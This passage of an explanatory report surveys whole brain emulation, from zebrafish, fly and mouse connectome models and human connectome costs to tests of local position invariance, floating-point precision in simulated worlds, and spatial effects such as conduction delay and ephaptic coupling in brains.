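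Another model, simZFish, has a simulated body and two cameras for eyes. It copies the reflex that makes a fish swim to hold its place when the scene around it moves, and a robot controlled by the model could hold its position in flowing water. But simZFish represents populations of neurons by their average firing rates, so it falls short of even a minimal emulation.

The most useful data may come from the ZAPBench fish. Researchers have imaged its brain with an electron microscope, and in September 2025 the report projected that its connectome would be ready in about a year. Modellers would then have one animal's wiring and the activity of nearly its whole brain, a combination hardly any other dataset provides.

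### The fruit fly

The fly is the largest animal with a finished map of its brain. Hundreds of scientists, helped by AI tools and volunteer proofreaders, took six years to complete it, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* That map covered only the brain, but two maps published in 2026, one of a female and one of a male, also include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. An international team published the female map in *Nature* in June. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the male map in *Cell* in September as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons, all proofread and sorted into 11,691 types. Januszewski and Jain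 (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the male map the largest brain map to date.

The earlier map led to the best whole-brain model of any animal. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modeled each of about 140,000 neurons as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit and took the roughly 50 million synaptic connections from the connectome. They inferred each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images, and from that whether it excited or inhibited its targets. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the mouthparts, and when they switched on touch neurons in the antennae, it spread to the neurons that make a fly groom. According to Schons, the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

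This result deserves more weight than most in the field, because the modellers didn't train the network to feed or groom. But both behaviours are stereotyped, and the model doesn't include learning, hunger or fullness, even though a real fly responds differently to sugar when it has just eaten.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company described this as an upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons, and Eon later gave the figure as about 140,000. The technical details come from Eon's blog post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed but openly describes the model's limits.

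Eon's engineers combined Shiu's brain model with the motion-vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues and a published fly body that has 87 joints. The program repeats a cycle every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model computes how activity spreads.
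3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and some motor neurons. Two of the descending neurons steer, for example, and another sets forward speed.
4. The body moves, which changes what the sensory neurons receive.

A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, but Eon uses only a handful. Its engineers set by hand how far a given firing rate turns the body. The brain model influences where the fly goes and when it stops, but separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. Eon acknowledges that the visual input is "somewhat 'decorative'", because it barely affects behaviour.

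Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded within weeks with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), her team connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to the body of a fly. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train an artificial network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, which shows that the trained network can produce walking even when the brain model is wrong for the body. Walking is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is right.

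Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). The article says that Eon, too, used reinforcement learning, but Eon's post describes controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the fly's gait came from training outside the connectome. A peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx* called Eon's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. Philip Shiu, who built the original brain model and now heads engineering at Eon, agreed that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

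Brunton's result doesn't undermine Shiu's earlier findings on feeding and grooming, since Shiu's model had no trained component between the sugar neurons and the feeding neurons. The obvious test for Eon's fly would be to randomly shuffle the connections in its brain model. If the shuffled fly still found its food and cleaned its antennae at the right moments, the real wiring would be contributing nothing.

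In the new map of the female fly, most neurons that control a muscle or organ get their strongest connections from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The brain's cognitive regions have only a weak influence on these local loops. The mapmakers calculated these influences by simulating how signals travel through the wiring, so experiments may yet contradict them. If the calculations are right, much of the fly's control over its body lies outside the brain, in circuits that Eon replaced with trained controllers. A future model could use the mapped circuits instead.

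### The mouse

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. Researchers have recorded the activity of about a million mouse neurons at once, all in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

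In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The headline overstates the model's realism. The team built the model from databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions, but nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the software had to generate most of the individual connections by rule. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on it, called it "a technical milestone", which is fair because the team showed that a computer can run a model of this size. The much smaller cortical model by Ito and colleagues is better evidence about biology, because they tested it on scenes it hadn't been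 trained on.

### A simulation the size of a human brain

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI). The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute. Schons calls the simulation the closest thing so far to a true human brain model, but also "basic".

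The model's wiring came from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. MRI shows the large pathways between brain regions but is far too coarse to show single cells or synapses, so the team made educated guesses about which neurons connect. They also had to limit neurons to an average of 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain.

The number of possible connections shows how much guesswork this involves. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 cells. If one neuron connected to 600 of these and to nothing else, there would be more than 10^1,100 possible sets of partners, and an MRI scan cannot show which set is the real one. The same is true of every other neuron in the brain.

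Most neuroscientists think memories are stored in neural connections and their strengths, so the guesses replace the structure that would make the model a copy of someone. The simulation may share the layout of the scanned researcher's large pathways, but it could not contain the researcher's childhood memories. It also doesn't meet the conditions for a minimal emulation, which require an accurate connectome. The model already has enough neurons, so adding more wouldn't help.

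There is far less real data on human wiring. In the mapped cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, people have fully proofread 104 neurons.

A newer project also aims to model the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) describes a plan to train a model on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Even if such a model predicted well, it could still be only a simulation rather than an emulation.

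### What a human connectome would cost

Reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the larval zebrafish price of $100 per neuron. This assumes that human neurons cost as much to reconstruct as those of larval zebrafish and that the price stays the same.

The first assumption is too generous, because a human brain has about 20 times as much tissue to image and trace per neuron as a zebrafish larva's. Human neurons are larger and have longer branches. If cost scales with volume instead, the fish price comes to about $125 million per cubic millimetre, and a human brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres would cost around $180 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

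The second assumption is too pessimistic, because prices are falling. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would need $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading, or about $100–300 per neuron. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough. He cites three advances: expansion microscopy that enlarges tissue to 20 times its size, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google tool that traces and proofreads neurons automatically. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse connectome for close to that price.

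| Starting point | Scaled by number of neurons | Scaled by volume |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per neuron, as in recent zebrafish projects | $8.6 trillion | $180 trillion |
| $100 million for a whole mouse brain, as Schons projects | $120 billion | $300 billion |

The estimates in the two rows differ by a factor of at least 70, so the cost of a human connectome depends mostly on whether the mouse projections prove accurate. Even the lowest figure is far beyond any existing neuroscience budget, though a rich government could pay it.

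The images would also need a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 points. At two bytes per point, images of a whole human brain would fill 2.8 zettabytes (2.8 billion terabytes), or about 33 gigabytes per neuron. The best compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave about 22 million terabytes. The finished connectome would take up only a few thousand terabytes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, so a project could discard images after tracing them, but it could then no longer check the tracing against the images.

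Proofreading has been the most expensive step and remains a bottleneck. At PATHFINDER's rate of about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, a cubic millimetre takes almost 15,000 hours. Finishing a mouse brain in five years would require about 170 such efforts running in parallel day and night, and a human brain would require nearly half a million.

Molecular labels make all this more expensive. If an emulation requires data on which receptors a synapse has, technicians must stain the tissue for particular proteins. A microscope can distinguish only a few labels in each pass, and the cost and amount of data grow in proportion to the number of rounds of staining and imaging.

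Money helps less with recording neural activity from the same individual. The activity has to be recorded while the person is alive and thinking, whereas a scan of the dead tissue can take as long as necessary. Human recordings come only from patients with electrodes in small areas of the brain, so modellers would have to infer nearly all the rest from anatomy.

### Running the model

Computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations a second, depending on whether the model treats it as a point or as five compartments. If human neurons needed no more than that, simulating a human brain would take between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations a second, and the supercomputer Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10^17. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, an essay on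 the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a lower figure of about 10^15, which a single high-end graphics processor could manage in 2023. That figure assumes that most of the brain's computation happens at the scale of synapses, and it could be much too low if smaller parts also matter.

Memory is harder. The report allows 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron, mainly to store separate numbers for each synapse. A mouse brain would therefore need 1 to 2 terabytes, and a leading GPU holds 288 gigabytes. At the same amount per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or between 4,500 and 9,000 of these GPUs, and more if human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons.

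When a neuron fires in a brain model spread over thousands of chips, the program has to deliver the spike to thousands of other neurons, many of them on other chips, before it can compute what those neurons do next. The processors then spend much of their time waiting for data, so the speed of the links between chips (interconnect bandwidth) limits how fast the model can run. The amount of traffic depends on which neurons connect to which, so nobody can calculate it precisely without an accurate connectome.

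### How much AI could speed things up

AI has helped most with tracing neurons. Recent methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, so proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it.

Even with unlimited automation, technicians would still have to fix, slice, expand, stain and image real tissue, according to the LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The essay estimates that the chemical preparation alone would take at least several weeks. Beyond that, the time depends on how many machines work in parallel. The Wellcome Trust's plan for the mouse brain had 20 electron microscopes running for five years. Finishing the same imaging in a month would take 1,200 of them, and a human brain, with about 3,000 times the volume, would need 3.6 million. Light microscopes with expanded tissue should be much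 faster, but the time would still depend on the number of machines.

On this argument, AI could greatly shorten the decades of proofreading, but a human emulation would still take a long time because somebody would have to build the factories first. The essay concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and that the technology would probably mature in time to matter only under a global moratorium on AI. The estimate of the physical minimum is the stronger part of the case, since nobody knows how fast advanced AI could build microscopes or invent better ones.

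### Forecasts

The most optimistic dated forecasts come from people who work on emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, could be emulated within the decade. It estimates that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so the forecast depends on funding. Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain emulated, probably in the next few decades, given further breakthroughs and an enormous investment. He had thought the idea absurd in 2023, when he saw the estimates for the mouse.

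McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who preserve bodies and brains in the hope of future revival. They invited 46 between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. The respondents thought whole brain emulation would probably be the first way to revive someone preserved by today's methods, and rated molecular nanotechnology nearly as feasible. They disagreed about whether an emulation would count as revival. Because they were comparing methods, their answers don't show that they expected emulation soon or thought it likely. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that people in this field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. The respondents' views on memory, at least, differed only modestly from those of neuroscientists. Of those who answered, 81 percent thought memory consists mainly of connections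 and synaptic strengths, compared with 70.5 percent of the neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed.

Those neuroscientists gave much later dates. Their median estimate for an even chance of emulating a human was 2125, and for a worm it was 2045. If they are right about the worm, an emulated fly within the decade looks very unlikely. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of emulation. A fly model could meet the conditions for a minimal emulation without learning anything, but a neuroscientist asked about emulating an animal may well have imagined one that learns.

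Even specialists at the same institute disagree about whether a mind could be transferred to a machine. Ila Fiete, who studies neural circuits at the McGovern Institute, thinks it could be possible, but that it will be hard to extend current methods to a whole brain when nobody knows what most of its circuits do. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff finds it "hard to imagine how this could be done", mainly because he doubts that a map of the neurons would explain conscious experience. A digital fly that could learn and remember would make most of the disagreement about when emulation will arrive easier to settle, though it might not change Jasanoff's mind.

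## Local position invariance in physics and in a simulated world

The physical principle of local position invariance applies to both the original brain and the computer that runs the emulation. It doesn't apply to the emulated person's simulated world, because the programmer who wrote that world's laws could have made them vary from place to place.

### One part of Einstein's principle

Local position invariance is one of three parts of the Einstein equivalence principle, the foundation of theories that treat gravity as curved spacetime, including general relativity. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014), a review of the field, defines the parts roughly as follows:

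- Weak equivalence principle: a small body in free fall follows the same path whatever its internal structure and composition.
- Local Lorentz invariance: a local non-gravitational experiment has the same outcome whatever the velocity of the freely falling laboratory that contains it. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relativistic formulation for dual one-way Doppler Cancellation Scheme observables*, add that the laboratory's orientation makes no difference either.
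- Local position invariance: such an experiment has the same outcome wherever and whenever in the universe somebody performs it.

Physicists test the weak equivalence principle by dropping different objects in the same place. They test Lorentz invariance by turning an apparatus or changing its speed, and position invariance by moving it or repeating the measurement later.

"Local" means that the laboratory is small enough for gravity to be practically uniform inside it. "Non-gravitational" excludes experiments on the attraction between masses, such as measuring the pull between two lead balls, but allows measuring the electric force between two charged bodies. Neurons work through electric forces and chemistry, so the principle applies to what happens in a brain.

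Local position invariance could turn out to be false. *Quantum Sensing Using Atomic Clocks for Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2024) points out that it would fail if a fundamental constant, such as the fine-structure constant, varied over space or time. The fine-structure constant sets the strength of electromagnetism, so if it varied from place to place, atoms would hold their electrons more tightly in some places than in others, and chemistry would vary too.

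### The clock test

Clocks at different heights run at different rates without violating local position invariance, because experiments inside a laboratory give the same results at either height. The difference appears only when somebody compares the clocks by sending signals between them. Figures in *Frequency Differences between Clocks on the Earth and the Moon* (Zhang, Müller and Kopeikin, 2025) imply that a clock on the Moon gains about 56 microseconds a day on a clock on Earth. Somebody who spent eighty years on the Moon would age about 1.6 seconds more than a twin at home, but they would notice nothing, because their watch, heart and neurons would all gain in the same proportion.

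The equivalence principle predicts how large the difference should be. Let a clock on the ground send light up to an identical clock at height h, and picture a laboratory that starts to fall as the light leaves. Inside it gravity has no effect, so the light keeps its frequency. The light needs a time h/c to arrive, where c is the speed of light. In that time the upper clock, which isn't falling, gains a speed of gh/c relative to the laboratory, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The upper clock is moving away from the light, so it receives a frequency lower by the fraction gh/c². Measured against the upper clock, the lower one runs slow. Physicists write the general test as

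Δν/ν = (1 + α) ΔU/c²

where ν is the clock's frequency, Δν the shift between the two clocks and ΔU the difference in gravitational potential (about gh near the ground). The argument assumes that the two clocks are still identical once they are in different places, and this is where it relies on local position invariance. If the principle holds, α is zero. If atoms worked differently higher up, there would be an extra shift and α would not be zero.

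The tightest limit comes from two of Europe's Galileo navigation satellites, which a rocket mistakenly left in elliptical orbits instead of circular ones in August 2014. Each satellite climbs and falls some 8,500 kilometres twice a day, so its clocks should run alternately faster and slower by a known amount. In *A gravitational redshift test using eccentric Galileo satellites*, Delva, Puchades and colleagues (2018) used 1,008 days of data and found α = (0.19 ± 2.48) × 10⁻⁵, which is consistent with zero.

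One of the two satellites, taken alone, gave an α of 6.75 × 10⁻⁵, almost five times the statistical uncertainty. Including errors in the orbit and the effects of temperature and magnetic fields on the clock raised the uncertainty to 5.62 × 10⁻⁵, so the apparent violation could easily be an instrumental error. In *Testing the gravitational redshift with Galileo satellites* (2019), the same team, Delva, Puchades and colleagues, repeated the analysis on two satellites in nearly circular orbits and found no false signal. This is a weak check, because those satellites hardly change height and the uncertainty was 800 times larger.

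Nosske, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on the ground, described in *Test of gravitational redshift by optical clocks at different latitudes*. They took a transportable strontium clock to Garching, near Munich, and compared it with an ytterbium clock in Braunschweig through 940 kilometres of optical fibre. They also compared the clocks side by side before and after the trip. Garching is about 400 metres higher than Braunschweig and four degrees further south, where the ground moves faster around the Earth's axis. Motion slows clocks, which cancels about two thirds of the gravitational shift, but physicists know this effect very precisely and can subtract it. The experiment was therefore about as sensitive as one with clocks 1,200 metres apart in height.

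For these two sites ΔU/c² is 1.271 × 10⁻¹³. Relativity predicts a net shift of 4.36607 × 10⁻¹⁴, including the effect of motion, and the clocks showed 4.36661 × 10⁻¹⁴. Dividing the difference, 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸, by ΔU/c² gives α = (4.3 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁵, so this test also shows no sign of a violation. Qin and colleagues calculate that optical clocks on satellites could in principle detect an α between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, but nobody has yet flown a complete system of this kind.

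The principle also covers time. In *Improved limits for violations of local position invariance from atomic clock comparisons*, Lange, Huntemann and colleagues (2020) compared two clocks based on different electron transitions in ytterbium ions. A change in the fine-structure constant would affect the two transitions differently, so the ratio of their frequencies would drift. Eleven measurements over 1,500 days limited any change in the constant to (1.0 ± 1.1) × 10⁻¹⁸ a year. If that holds over an eighty-year life, the constant changes by at most a few parts in 10¹⁶. Lange and colleagues note that some astronomical observations suggest the constant varies across the universe, but no laboratory experiment had found a violation.

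### What follows for a brain

These limits are far stricter than a brain needs. Even if α were 5 × 10⁻⁵, the extra shift between sea level and the top of Everest would be about five parts in 10¹⁷, and neurons are so noisy that a change this small could hardly matter.

A brain that works in Lima will therefore work by the same laws in Oslo or in orbit, provided that its conditions stay the same. Astronauts' bodies change in weightlessness, but this doesn't violate the principle, because the ground no longer pushes up on them. Under the principle, the same experiment gives the same result everywhere, and changing the forces on a brain, its temperature or its blood supply makes it a different experiment. Likewise, a computer running an emulation in Iceland would produce the same results in Singapore, given the same power and cooling.

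Local position invariance doesn't imply that a surgeon could rearrange a brain's neurons without affecting how the brain works. The principle applies to moving a whole laboratory, which preserves the distances between its instruments. Moving one neuron away from the others alters those distances and therefore changes the apparatus.

Local position invariance also doesn't imply that silicon could replace cells. Under the weak equivalence principle, a brain and a computer dropped in a vacuum would fall at the same rate despite their different materials, but this isn't evidence that they would think alike. The philosopher David Chalmers's thesis of organizational invariance does allow a change of material, because it holds that mental properties survive any change that preserves the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. But this thesis is about minds, and clock tests of local position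 invariance don't support it.

Local position invariance doesn't imply that a copy of a person is the same person. Two strontium clocks in different cities tick alike but are still two clocks. Exact copies of a brain in those cities would also obey the same laws, but that wouldn't settle whether either copy was the original person.

### The same rule at every simulated place

A simulated world can have a similar principle, though calling it local position invariance extends the term beyond physics. A brain or body's simulated position is its place in the coordinates of its simulated world. The extended principle is that the program uses the same update rule at every simulated position. A programmer decides whether this principle holds, rather than having to find out as physicists do with nature, but can also break it by accident.

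Cellular automata are the simplest worlds that satisfy it. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, and at each step every cell takes a new state that depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rule never mentions coordinates. Let s be the state of the whole grid, F one step of the rule, and T a shift of the whole pattern by some whole number of cells. Then

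F(T(s)) = T(F(s))

Shifting a pattern and then running it gives the same result as running it and then shifting it, because every cell in the pattern has the same neighbours after the shift as before. Since this holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps. For example, a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally by one cell every four steps, moves the same way near the middle of the map as it does three million cells to the east. For the result to hold everywhere, the grid must have no edges or must wrap around so that its opposite sides meet. The result covers only shifts by whole cells, because a pattern can't be shifted by half a cell.

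A grid that has the same rules everywhere can still favour some directions. In Life, a change can spread by at most one cell per step, including diagonally. After 100 steps it can reach 100 cell widths along a row and about 141 along a diagonal, so the maximum speed is 41 percent higher on the diagonal. If a programmer built a brain on such a grid and let its nerve signals travel at the maximum speed, turning the head by 45 degrees could change the order in which spikes arrive. In physics, the rule that orientation makes no difference is part of local Lorentz invariance rather than local position invariance.

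### How rounding breaks the invariance

Many virtual worlds store positions as numbers instead of cells in a grid, often in 32-bit floating point. This format keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits, so it stores larger numbers less precisely. For positions between 2^k and 2^(k+1) metres, the gap between one storable position and the next is 2^(k−23) metres. This gap matters for a synapse because the synaptic cleft, which neurotransmitters cross, is only about 20 nanometres wide.

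| Distance from the map's origin | Gap between storable positions | Width of a synaptic cleft, in gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.9 nm | 21 |
| 10 cm | 7.5 nm | 2.7 |
| 10 m | 1 micrometre | 0.02 |
| 10 km | 1 mm | 0.00002 |

A program might store the positions of both sides of every synapse in the city's coordinates and subtract one from the other to find the width of the cleft. Ten centimetres from the origin, rounding would turn a 20-nanometre cleft into one of 15 or 22 nanometres. In a suburb 10 kilometres away, the two sides would almost always round to the same number, making the width zero. If all three coordinates were that large, a cubic millimetre of cortex, with all its synapses, would shrink to roughly one point. The emulated person's brain would stop working properly somewhere on the way to the suburb, even though the program has no rule that treats the suburb differently.

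To avoid this, the program can store one position for the head and, for each synapse, an offset of at most about 10 centimetres from the head's centre. When the person walks across town, only the position of the head changes. The offsets would still be more precise near the centre of the brain than at its surface. A designer could make the precision uniform by using 32-bit whole numbers, which divide 20 centimetres into equal steps of 0.05 nanometres.

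Using 64-bit floating-point numbers also helps, since the gap at 10 kilometres is then only about 0.002 nanometres. But the gap still grows with distance, and at the Earth's distance from the Sun it would be 0.03 millimetres.

An emulation would not have this problem if it looked up the strength and delay of each connection in a table, because coordinates would not enter the calculation. Coordinates matter when the program computes something from the brain's geometry, such as how neuropeptides diffuse between cells or whether a growing axon has reached a new target cell.

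Programmers can test this kind of invariance more strictly than physicists can test theirs. They can run a brain twice from the same stored state, at two simulated positions, with the same inputs and random numbers, and compare the spikes. The two runs should agree to the last bit, whereas physicists can only put an upper limit on α. Even a tiny disagreement would be a concern, because it could grow.

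### What a resident could find out

Residents of a simulated world might try to discover how somebody built it. Physicists already simulate volumes of space a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres) to study the strong nuclear force, by replacing space and time with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) supposed that our universe is a much larger simulation of this kind, on a cubic grid, and asked what its residents would observe.

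On a grid with spacing b, the energy E of a massless particle such as a photon depends on its momentum k according to

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk_x/2) + sin²(bk_y/2) + sin²(bk_z/2)

in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1. When k is small compared with 1/b, this reduces to the ordinary relation E = k, and all directions are alike. The first correction lowers the energy by a fraction (bk)²/12 for a particle that moves along an axis of the grid, but only by (bk)²/18 along the long diagonal of a cube. If bk is 0.001, the two directions differ by about 3 parts in 100 million. Only particles with very high energy would clearly reveal the grid.

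The most energetic particles observed are cosmic rays, which become rare above roughly 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV; a proton's mass is equivalent to about 1 GeV). The usual explanation is that more energetic rays lose energy when they collide with radiation left over from the early universe. But a grid with spacing b would also impose a maximum energy, of about 1/b. Since cosmic rays reach about 10¹¹ GeV, b can't be larger than about 10⁻²⁷ metres. If the grid caused the cut-off, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly from different directions, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

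This bound applies only to a simulation that uses a rigid cubic grid. It assumes that protons, which are made of smaller particles, obey the same energy relation as elementary particles. It also assumes that gravity and the weak nuclear force can be put on a grid, which physicists had not managed to do when the paper appeared. Beane and colleagues derived weaker bounds from the magnetism of the muon and from measurements of the fine-structure constant. They concede that better grid methods would largely hide these effects, and that probably only the earliest simulators would not use such methods. No such test works if the simulators correct the results.

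A uniform cubic grid is the same at every grid point, so the pattern in the cosmic rays would reveal special directions but not special places. To discover that places differ, residents would have to do the same experiment in two places, as physicists do with clocks. In the badly rounded city, residents whose brains still worked in the suburb could try to set two small objects half a millimetre apart there and in the town square. This would work in the town square, but in the suburb the objects would end up either together or a full millimetre apart.

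Some differences between districts would be undetectable from inside a single district. If the computer ran one district at half speed, its clocks, hearts and thoughts would all slow down together, so no experiment confined to that district would reveal the change. Residents could discover it by exchanging signals with another district, just as physicists could compare a clock on the Moon with one on Earth. If the whole world slowed down, they could learn of it only through information from outside.

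### Breaking the invariance on purpose

The main reason to treat places differently is to save computation. A room of 75 cubic metres, computed in cells a millimetre wide, needs 75 billion cells. A city 10 kilometres square and 100 metres high would need 10¹⁹ of them, but only 10 billion if the cells were a metre wide. In simulations of the strong force, the computation needed is roughly proportional to the inverse sixth power of the grid spacing, so doubling the spacing reduces it by a factor of about 64. Beane and colleagues expect future simulators to save computation with meshes that adapt to the scale of what is happening.

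A designer could therefore compute a place in detail only when somebody is there to perceive it. The level of detail would depend on the distance to the nearest resident, so no location would be special. The coarse calculation would still have to leave things roughly as the detailed one would have left them. For example, a candle left burning in an empty room should be shorter when its owner comes back. A suspicious resident might leave a camera recording through a microscope, so the program would also have to compute in detail whatever the camera records.

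The program should compute every resident's brain by the same rule wherever the resident goes, even if it simulates the scenery in less detail in some districts. If it simulated brains more coarsely there too, a resident could lose memories or skills by moving.

People might also want places with different laws, such as a park where falls do no damage or a hill with the Moon's gravity. These laws would act on bodies and objects, but a courtroom where nobody could lie would need a law that acts on the brain. That law would alter everyone who walked in, even though the programmer had edited only the room.

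## Position inside the emulated brain and inside the machine

An emulated brain has two kinds of position besides its place in the simulated city. Relative position means the distances and directions between the parts of one brain. Hardware position means the physical place where a computer stores and processes each part. Relative position affects how a brain works, so an emulation must reproduce those effects. Hardware position should have no effect on what the emulated person thinks, so engineers should be able to move half of a brain's data to another building without changing any of the person's memories or decisions.

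### Conduction delay

A spike takes time to travel along an axon. If the axon is 10 centimetres long and the spike moves at 5 metres a second, it arrives after 0.1/5 = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds.

These delays determine which signals arrive together. Suppose each of two spikes raises a neuron's voltage by 6 millivolts, the neuron fires at 10 millivolts above rest, and the voltage decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. If the spikes arrive together, the voltage rises by 12 millivolts and the neuron fires. If one axon is 5 centimetres longer, with the same connectome and synaptic strengths, its spike arrives 10 milliseconds later. By then the effect of the other spike has shrunk to 2.2 millivolts, so the total reaches only 8.2 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.

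In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) measured signal delays between brain regions in 74 epilepsy patients aged 4 to 51 who had electrodes on the surface of their brains. They stimulated one spot with a brief pulse of current and timed the first response elsewhere. Signals travelled along the long fibre bundles between distant regions at about 3 to 6 metres a second in adults and half as fast in children. Typical adult delays were 20 to 30 milliseconds.

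That timing runs to the peak of the response, so it includes the reaction of the receiving cells as well as the travel time. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* instead reports how the start of the response shifted with distance, which gives a speed of about 13 metres a second. This figure is very rough, because distance explained only 5 percent of the variation in that study. Axons without myelin, the insulating sheath, are much slower. *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network* uses 0.3 metres a second for those within the cortex. At that speed, a spike takes more than 3 milliseconds to travel one millimetre.

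### Diffusion

At a synapse, a neurotransmitter crosses a gap of tens of nanometres and acts within about a millisecond. Neuromodulators often travel further. In *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024) estimate that dopamine leaves a cell at a concentration of hundreds of millimolar and probably falls to the nanomolar range within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. This is at least a million-fold drop, so moving a receptor by the width of a cell body could greatly change the signal it receives. For serotonin in one part of the cortex, the average distance from a possible release site to a receptor is about 8 micrometres.

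Researchers disagree about how far a single release of dopamine acts. *Decoding the Dopamine Signal in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex* cites predictions for another brain region, the striatum, that range from 7 or 8 micrometres to more than 20. A sphere with a radius of 20 micrometres has about 19 times the volume of one with a radius of 7.5, so the choice of radius greatly affects how many receptors a model would activate. Existing sensors average over too much space and time to settle the question. According to Özçete and colleagues, nobody yet knows how dopamine receptors are arranged around release sites. A scan with molecular labels might show this arrangement.

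### Electric fields

Active neurons also create electric fields, which slightly change the voltage of nearby neurons. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. To separate it from synaptic signals, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, 2021) cut slices of visual cortex in two and left the halves touching, with no synapses connecting them. They then triggered waves of activity in one half with tiny drops of glutamate, a neurotransmitter.

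The waves measured about 530 microvolts where they began, 6.7 microvolts across the cut at a distance of 1.5 millimetres, and 3.5 at 3 millimetres. These signals are tiny, but when the researchers changed the rhythm of the drops, the rhythm of the other half shifted in the same direction in 10 of 16 slices, after about 17 seconds on average. They then turned one half upside down, so that its deep layers lay beside the other half's upper layers. The field still crossed the cut, but the other half's rhythm no longer shifted. They tested only three slices this way, but if the result holds up, a model of field coupling must include the direction neurons point as well as their distance.

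The electric fields in a living brain are strong enough to affect neural activity. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* lists field strengths measured in behaving animals: 1.2 millivolts per millimetre during slow waves and 2 to 4 during theta, a faster rhythm. In an experiment cited by *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, artificial fields of 0.5 millivolts per millimetre were enough to change the activity of cortical slices. In recordings described in *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, fields that changed the voltage of neurons by less than half a millivolt still influenced when the neurons fired, mainly when the field varied fewer than eight times a second.

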